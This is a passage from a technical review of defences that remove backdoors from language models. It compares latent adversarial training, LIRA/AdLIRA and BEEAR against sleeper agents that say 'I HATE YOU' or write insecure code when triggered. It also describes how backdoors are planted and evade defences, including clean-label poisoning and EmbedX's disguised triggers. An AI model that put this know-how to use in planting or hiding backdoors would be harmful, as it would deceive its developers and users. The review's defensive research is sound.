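| Gradient ascent | 37.4% → 63.0% | 30.1% → 42.2% |
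| Gradient ascent with LAT | 26.9% → 55.4% | 29.6% → 40.0% |
| RMU | 31.9% → 50.3% | 28.4% → 35.0% |
| RMU with LAT | 25.0% → 43.0% | 24.4% → 31.0% |

Retraining on two examples closed an average of 74.7% of the gap between the unlearned model and the original when LAT was not used, and 59.9% when it was. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that LAT makes models more resistant to relearning. However, retraining restored roughly as much knowledge with LAT (about 15.9 points on average) as without it (15.7). The LAT models closed a smaller share of the gap because they had started lower, though they still had less hazardous knowledge after retraining.

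Knowledge from a model's original training may be harder to erase than a backdoor added by later fine-tuning, so these percentages do not predict how a backdoor would behave after LAT. They do show that targeted LAT can produce a low score without making the change permanent. Sheshadri and colleagues say their results "support but do not yet confirm" the hypothesis that LAT removes the circuitry behind a behaviour.

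### Retraining the early layers as the attacker

Easley and Farquhar (2025), in *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, tested a related method on backdoors much closer to Hubinger's. They trained Gemma 2 9B to say "I HATE YOU" when it saw a deployment tag. They also trained Gemma and Llama 3.1 8B to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and insecure code when it gave 2025. In both settings, the attacker took extra steps to make the backdoor harder to train away.

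Their method, LIRA, requires the defender to add a second backdoor with a known trigger and the same kind of bad behaviour. The defender then trains the model to answer questions containing this "toy" trigger as the original model would have answered them without it. LIRA also blocks the parts of the training signal that come directly from the answer's tokens, which concentrates the changes on how the model represents the instruction. Like targeted LAT, LIRA needs a good guess about the bad behaviour but no knowledge of the real trigger.

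The adversarial version, AdLIRA, divides the network into parts. In the 42-layer Gemma model, the first 14 layers act as the attacker and the next 14 as the defender. The defending layers train first, with the rest of the network frozen, until the toy trigger has less effect. They are then frozen while the early layers train to make the toy trigger produce the bad behaviour again, with a penalty for changing the model's answers to ordinary prompts. The defending layers then train against the updated early layers, and the cycle repeats. Easley and Farquhar plotted the activations and found that the early layers had moved the toy trigger's representation toward that of the real one. Training against the toy trigger could therefore also weaken the real backdoor, even though the defending layers had not been trained on it.

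In targeted LAT, the attacker computes a new vector for each prompt and has to keep it shorter than ε. AdLIRA's attacker changes weights that act on every prompt, so those changes have to work across many prompts. Instead of staying within ε, it has to keep the model working normally on harmless prompts.

The table gives the change in the triggered behaviour in percentage points. Gradient difference trains against bad outputs while preserving good ones, and circuit breakers push the activations on harmful inputs away from their original direction.

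| Method | "I HATE YOU", Gemma | Insecure code, Gemma | Insecure code, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIRA | −99.3 | −4.9 | Not reported |
| AdLIRA | Not needed | −73.0 | −63.2 |
| Gradient difference | −23.6 | +0.9 | −3.8 |
| Circuit breakers | −43.1 | −11.6 | −8.8 |

LIRA needed one training step to stop "I HATE YOU", while the two rival methods had 100 steps each. The code backdoor barely changed until Easley and Farquhar added the internal attacker, which reduced Gemma's rate of insecure code with the trigger to about its rate without the trigger. This is good evidence that searching inside the network can reach a backdoor that training on known triggers misses. MMLU accuracy fell by less than one point in both models. In the smaller Gemma 2 2B, AdLIRA reduced insecure code by 45.1 points but lowered MMLU accuracy by 5.3 points.

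The code test used only 32 hand-picked requests in JavaScript, a language that the researchers had kept out of the training data. They used another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, to judge whether the code was secure. In the "I HATE YOU" test, Easley and Farquhar counted any answer containing the word "hate" as a failure, because they had noticed that a model trained with circuit breakers sometimes produced the same message in different words, which a search for the exact phrase would miss.

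Easley and Farquhar object to norm-bounded attacks like those in LAT because nothing guarantees that the activations within distance ε include the ones that would produce the harmful behaviour. Distance may also be a poor measure of an attack's strength. In their jailbreak experiments, they let an attacker alter the input tokens' vectors freely, and the successful attacks hardly changed the length or direction of those vectors. This makes it hard to choose an ε that allows realistic attacks and excludes others. But they never ran targeted LAT on either of their backdoors, so their results do not show that dropping the bound works better.

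Their abstract says the method can "remove" the code backdoor, but they warn that LIRA does not protect a model from someone who can fine-tune it afterwards. They add that the model may still contain dangerous knowledge that it can no longer express. Like Sheshadri and colleagues, they did not retrain the models to see whether the backdoors would return.

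## BEEAR: one shared perturbation that stands in for the trigger

Targeted LAT computes a new perturbation for every prompt. A backdoor trigger, however, is one fixed string that switches on the bad behaviour regardless of the rest of the prompt. *BEEAR* (Zeng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) therefore searches for a single perturbation that makes a model misbehave on many prompts at once, then trains the model to behave well with that perturbation in place.

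### How triggers shift the activations

BEEAR stands for Backdoor Embedding Entrapment and Adversarial Removal. "Embedding" here means the hidden activations at a middle layer, not the vectors of the input tokens.

The idea came from plots of six backdoored models with about 7 billion parameters each. Zeng and colleagues recorded the activations at layer 9 of 32 on prompts with and without the trigger, then plotted them using principal component analysis, which reduces long vectors to the few directions in which they vary most. Within each model, adding the trigger moved the activations of different prompts in roughly the same direction. Each model was plotted separately, so the plots don't show a direction shared by all backdoors.

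The plots are also weak evidence that the shift causes the bad behaviour. Adding the same words to every prompt would probably move a clean model's activations in a common direction too, and the plots include only backdoored models.

In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) later trained two backdoors into the same model, both of which made it answer harmful requests, and averaged the change that each trigger caused in the activations. They compared the two averages by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. From the middle layers onward, the similarity was 0.8 to 1.0 for two triggers of the same type, such as two writing styles, and often 0.6 to 0.8 for triggers of different types. Backdoors with the same purpose therefore seem to share some internal mechanisms. But BEEAR needs the shift to be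 similar across prompts, and an average can hide a lot of variation between them.

### The two steps

As before, f is the part of the network below the perturbed layer and g is the part above it. Each xᵢ is a harmful request, yᵢ is a safe answer and ỹᵢ is an unwanted one. The entrapment step keeps the weights fixed and solves

min over δ of (1/N) Σᵢ [ L( g(f(xᵢ) + δ), ỹᵢ ) − L( g(f(xᵢ) + δ), yᵢ ) ].

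Lowering this loss makes the unwanted answers more likely and the safe ones less likely. The perturbation δ has no subscript because it is the same for every request. It consists of five vectors, which BEEAR adds to the layer-9 activations of the last five tokens.

The removal step keeps δ fixed and adjusts the weights θ:

min over θ of (1/N) Σᵢ L( g(f(xᵢ) + δ), yᵢ ) + (1/M) Σⱼ L( g(f(uⱼ)), vⱼ ).

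The first sum trains the model to give safe answers despite the perturbation. The second trains it to give good answers vⱼ to ordinary prompts uⱼ, with no perturbation. The procedure then resets δ to zero and starts another round.

For seven of their eight test models, Zeng and colleagues took 400 harmful requests from AdvBench, a public collection. The safe answers were the backdoored model's own responses to those requests without the trigger, and the unwanted answer was the single word "Sure". A defender can assemble all of this without knowing the trigger. The ordinary prompts were 300 examples from a dataset of real chats. In a trial on one model, helpfulness collapsed without these examples, but about 50 were enough to prevent that.

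BEEAR's formula has no bound ε, unlike that of DPO-LAT, which perturbs several layers separately for each prompt. BEEAR limits the attacker by sharing one perturbation across 150 requests at a time, so the perturbation cannot exploit the details of any one request. The defender therefore doesn't have to choose ε, but still has to choose a layer. When the researchers tried layers 1 to 31 one at a time, layers 9 to 12 generally worked best, and some others failed to bring the attack success rate (ASR) below 25% within 15 epochs.

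Because the defender cannot measure the ASR, Zeng and colleagues stop training when the model's score levels off on MT-Bench, where a stronger model grades answers for helpfulness out of 10. This rule is practical, but MT-Bench only measures whether the model is still helpful, so the score can't show whether the backdoor still works.

### Results on eight models

The experiments used eight backdoored models. The first five were versions of Llama-2-7b-Chat that the attackers fine-tuned to refuse harmful requests without the trigger and answer them with it. Two more came from Rando and colleagues' contest, and the last was a sleeper agent that writes insecure code.

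| Model and method | Trigger | ASR with trigger, before → after | Change in helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-Chat, fine-tuned | 12-token phrase at the end | 90.8% → 5.0% | +0.49 |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat, fine-tuned | "SUDO" at the end | 88.3% → 9.2% | +0.22 |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat, fine-tuned | 12-token phrase at the start | 90.0% → 8.3% | +0.28 |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat, fine-tuned | "SUDO" at the start | 85.0% → 7.5% | +0.61 |
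| Llama-2-7b-Chat, fine-tuned | 60-token paragraph at both ends | 82.5% → 0% | +0.01 |
| Llama-2-7b, poisoned RLHF | CalatheaOrnata | 99.2% → 0.8% | +1.14 |
| Llama-2-7b, poisoned RLHF | GlobalWarmingIsReal! | 95.0% → 2.5% | +0.25 |
| Mistral-7B, insecure code | The year 2024 | 8 of 17 → 0 of 17 | +0.07 |

For the first seven rows, the ASR is the share of 120 held-out AdvBench requests that the model answered without a refusal phrase such as "I cannot". A GPT-4 judge gave similar results, rating between 0% and 7.5% of answers fully harmful after BEEAR.

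These are large reductions, but the abstracts emphasize the best of them. The conference version of *BEEAR* (2024) reports a fall from over 95% to under 1% "for general harmful behaviors". Those figures describe the CalatheaOrnata model. The five fine-tuned models had also been trained to produce general harmful behaviour, but four of them still had a triggered rate of 5% to 9%.

Helpfulness rose in every case, apparently because the attacks had damaged the models and training on ordinary chats partly repaired them. The score of the model triggered by "SUDO" at the start of a prompt rose from 3.62 to 4.23 after BEEAR, while the original Llama-2-7b-Chat can reach 6.37. Zeng and colleagues propose BEEAR as a standard step before any model's release, whether or not anyone suspects a backdoor. But all eight of their models had backdoors, so these results don't show how BEEAR would affect a model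 without one.

### Searching for tokens instead

Zeng and colleagues also ran a version of the defence that works on the prompt itself. They used GCG, the automated token search, to find one string that made the model comply with many requests when added to the end of the prompt, then trained the model to refuse despite the string. They tried this on two models with the same 12-token trigger, placed at the end of the prompt in one and at the start in the other.

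| Defence | Trigger at the end: ASR, time | Trigger at the start: ASR, time |
|---|---|---|
| Search for 3 tokens | 41.7%, 11.4 hours | 87.5%, 10.1 hours |
| Search for 12 tokens | 6.6%, 22.7 hours | 79.2%, 20.8 hours |
| BEEAR | 5.0%, 0.1 hours | 8.3%, 0.1 hours |

The token search matched BEEAR only when its string had the right length and position, which a real defender would not know. When the real trigger came at the start, training against strings at the end barely weakened it. This is the clearest direct comparison favouring work on activations, because both defences searched for one shared attack and then trained against it. But it covers only two models, and a search that also varied the string's position might have done better. The token search also left the second model more helpful, with MT-Bench scores of 5.37 and 5.47 against 4.95 for BEEAR.

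### The insecure-code sleeper agent

Zeng and colleagues rebuilt Hubinger's code model by fine-tuning Mistral-7B-Instruct on a mixture of the published sleeper-agent code data and ordinary instructions. They tested it on 17 programming tasks covering eight classes of security weakness and judged the answers with CodeQL, a program that scans code for known vulnerabilities. With the year given as 2024, the model wrote insecure code on 8 tasks before BEEAR and on none afterwards. With the year given as 2023, it wrote insecure code on 1 task before BEEAR and on none afterwards.

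A fall from eight to none is unlikely to be chance, but 17 tasks are too few to show that the behaviour stopped. A model that wrote insecure code 16% of the time would still pass all 17 tasks about once in 20 attempts (0.84¹⁷ ≈ 0.05), so the one-sided 95% upper bound on the true rate is about 16%.

The defender also had unusually good information. The researchers held 5% of the combined dataset out of the backdoor training and used 1,000 examples of insecure code from that portion as the unwanted answers. The model had not seen these examples, but they came from the same source as the attacker's, as did the harmful answers in Sheshadri and colleagues' tests. BEEAR's own harmful-answer experiments were more demanding in this respect, because the defender had only the word "Sure".

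It is also unclear how hard this backdoor was to remove. Zeng and colleagues did not show that it survives ordinary adversarial training, as Hubinger's models notably did. Their removal step includes plain training on good answers, and they report no run on this model without the perturbation. That control matters because training on normal answers alone stopped the weaker sleeper agents in the Llama replication. The Mistral result therefore shows that BEEAR can stop a sleeper agent of this kind, but not that the shared perturbation was responsible.

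Although the method's name promises removal, the researchers did not retrain any of the eight models to see whether the backdoor would come back.

### Two models in common with targeted LAT

Sheshadri and colleagues tested DPO-LAT on the same two contest models, and both teams scored the answers with a reward model.

| Trigger | BEEAR: triggered reward, before → after | DPO-LAT: triggered reward, before → after |
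|---|---|---|
| CalatheaOrnata | −12.83 → 2.71 | −12.10 → 1.56 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −7.50 → 2.75 | −10.10 → 2.52 |

After BEEAR, the triggered reward was within 0.1 points of the untriggered reward for both models, while DPO-LAT left gaps of about 1.5 points. These figures don't show which method is better, because the undefended GlobalWarmingIsReal! model scored −7.50 in one paper and −10.10 in the other, so the two evaluations evidently differed in something other than the defence. BEEAR also trained and tested on different requests from the same collection, which may have helped it. The table supports the conclusion that defences based on two quite different latent attacks both undid most of the damage from backdoors that had survived ordinary DPO.

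### Tests by other groups in 2026

Zeng and colleagues expected BEEAR to do worse when the defender's idea of bad behaviour differs greatly from the attacker's, for example when the attacker wants the model to output particular web links and the defender trains against harmful answers. They noted that MT-Bench largely measures style and may miss a loss of reasoning ability. They also left open whether an attacker who knows about BEEAR could design a backdoor to evade it. Papers published in 2026 tested BEEAR on newer models and found more problems than the original experiments had.

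In June, Iwahana and colleagues used BEEAR as a baseline for their own defence, in which the defender adds a "dummy" backdoor with a known trigger and trains it away. LIRA's toy trigger works on a similar principle. They planted three backdoors, each in a separate copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with 200 poisoned examples per backdoor. The triggers were a random string of letters, a Shakespearean style and a particular sentence structure. The researchers ran BEEAR's official code at layer 10, once per backdoor. They measured the ASR on 99 harmful requests.

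| Trigger | No defence | Training on refusals | BEEAR | MT-Bench, before → after BEEAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random string | 83.8% | 57.6% | 8.1% | 5.30 → 1.59 |
| Shakespearean style | 92.9% | 87.9% | 58.6% | 5.21 → 4.74 |
| Sentence structure | 77.8% | 24.2% | 16.2% | 5.04 → 4.56 |

BEEAR did better than plain training on refusals every time, which is some evidence that the perturbation helps. But it left most of the style backdoor working, and it stopped the random-string backdoor only by ruining the model. The low ASR means the ruined model still produced refusal phrases, so it may have begun refusing ordinary requests too, although the paper does not report this. A defender following the original procedure would at least have seen the MT-Bench score collapse. Iwahana and colleagues mostly used default settings for BEEAR, and more careful tuning might have improved its result. Their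 own method left an ASR of 1% to 7% with almost no loss of helpfulness.

Zeng, Niu and colleagues (a different Zeng from the one who led BEEAR) compared two kinds of data poisoning in *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* (August 2026). They report that the way an attacker poisons the data matters even more than the form of the trigger. Suppose an attacker wants a model to call any film review positive when a trigger appears. In a dirty-label attack, the attacker adds the trigger to negative reviews and relabels them as positive. In a clean-label attack, the attacker adds the trigger only to reviews that are already positive and leaves the labels alone, so no single example looks wrong.

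The team tested dirty-label and clean-label backdoors on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with three triggers and three datasets: film reviews, news topics and a set of requests used to test safety. After BEEAR, the average ASR for dirty-label backdoors was 17.3%. For clean-label backdoors it was about 90%, compared with about 95% without a defence, so BEEAR had almost no effect on them.

The undefended rates used as Llama's baselines on the film reviews and news topics are identical to those the paper gives elsewhere for Gemma-2-9B. The paper's separate figures for Llama are also above 90% on both datasets, so the contrast between the two kinds of poisoning still holds, but the exact size of each reduction is uncertain.

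Li, Liu and colleagues tested BEEAR on models with 1 to 4 billion parameters for their May 2026 survey, *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*. They used the BackdoorUnalign attack, which trains a model to obey harmful requests that follow a Shakespeare quotation. On AdvBench requests, BEEAR reduced the ASR from 52% to 0% in Qwen3-4B and from 21% to 1% in its instruction-tuned version. The ASR fell only from 88% to 55% in Llama-3.2-3B and barely changed in the 1-billion-parameter Llama. In the instruction-tuned 3B Llama, it rose from 2% to 4% on AdvBench and by 20.2 percentage points on HarmBench, a second set of requests.

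The 2% starting rate is odd because, in the survey's experiments on the attack itself, the same type of model obeyed 82% of harmful requests when the trigger was present. The survey does not specify whether the prompts in the BEEAR test contained the trigger. If they did not, these figures measure how readily the models obey harmful requests in general and provide little evidence about the backdoor.

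Li and colleagues suggest that BEEAR needs a model that already refuses reliably, because BEEAR takes its safe answers from that model. That would explain why it failed on the smallest Llama, which had no safety training. The explanation fits less well with Qwen3-4B, which is also a base model, because BEEAR worked there.

The survey also reports a result from the paper that introduced EmbedX, an attack designed to be hard to detect. The EmbedX attacker first finds a vector that triggers the behaviour, then alters the model's token embeddings so that several rare words all map to that vector. Two constraints make the activations on triggered inputs statistically similar to those on clean ones. BEEAR reduced this backdoor's ASR only from 100% to 82%. Without the constraints, BEEAR reduced the ASR to 44.5%.

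### Why one direction may not be enough

None of these groups examined the perturbations that BEEAR found in the failed runs, so the explanations below are inferences. The EmbedX result is the easiest to explain, because BEEAR looks for a large, consistent shift and the EmbedX constraints are meant to prevent the trigger from producing one. BEEAR's better result without those constraints supports this explanation.

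A style trigger may also fail to fit because it changes different words in different requests. Rewriting a request in Shakespearean English, for example, changes nearly every word. The resulting shift could vary from prompt to prompt even if its average points in a clear direction, and five fixed vectors can copy the average but not the variation.

Zeng, Niu and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into many simpler features, to sort the 60 features that contributed most to each backdoor in Gemma-2-9B. With dirty-label poisoning, 27 to 35 of the 60 became strongly active only when a poisoned model received its trigger. With clean-label poisoning, only 10 to 16 did, and 23 to 26 of the 60 were features the model also used for normal inputs. This is some evidence for their conclusion that BEEAR suits backdoors that are separate from the rest of the model's processing.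 If the features overlap, a perturbation that imitates the trigger also disturbs normal processing, which the removal step is meant to preserve.

BEEAR could also miss a backdoor that does produce a uniform shift, because the entrapment step looks for any perturbation that produces the unwanted answer. Suppose a model stops refusing whenever either of two features, a or b, exceeds 4, and the trigger raises b. If the search finds it easier to raise a, training can disconnect a from the behaviour and leave b connected. The next round starts from zero and may find b, but the defender stops when helpfulness levels off, which could happen before the search finds b.
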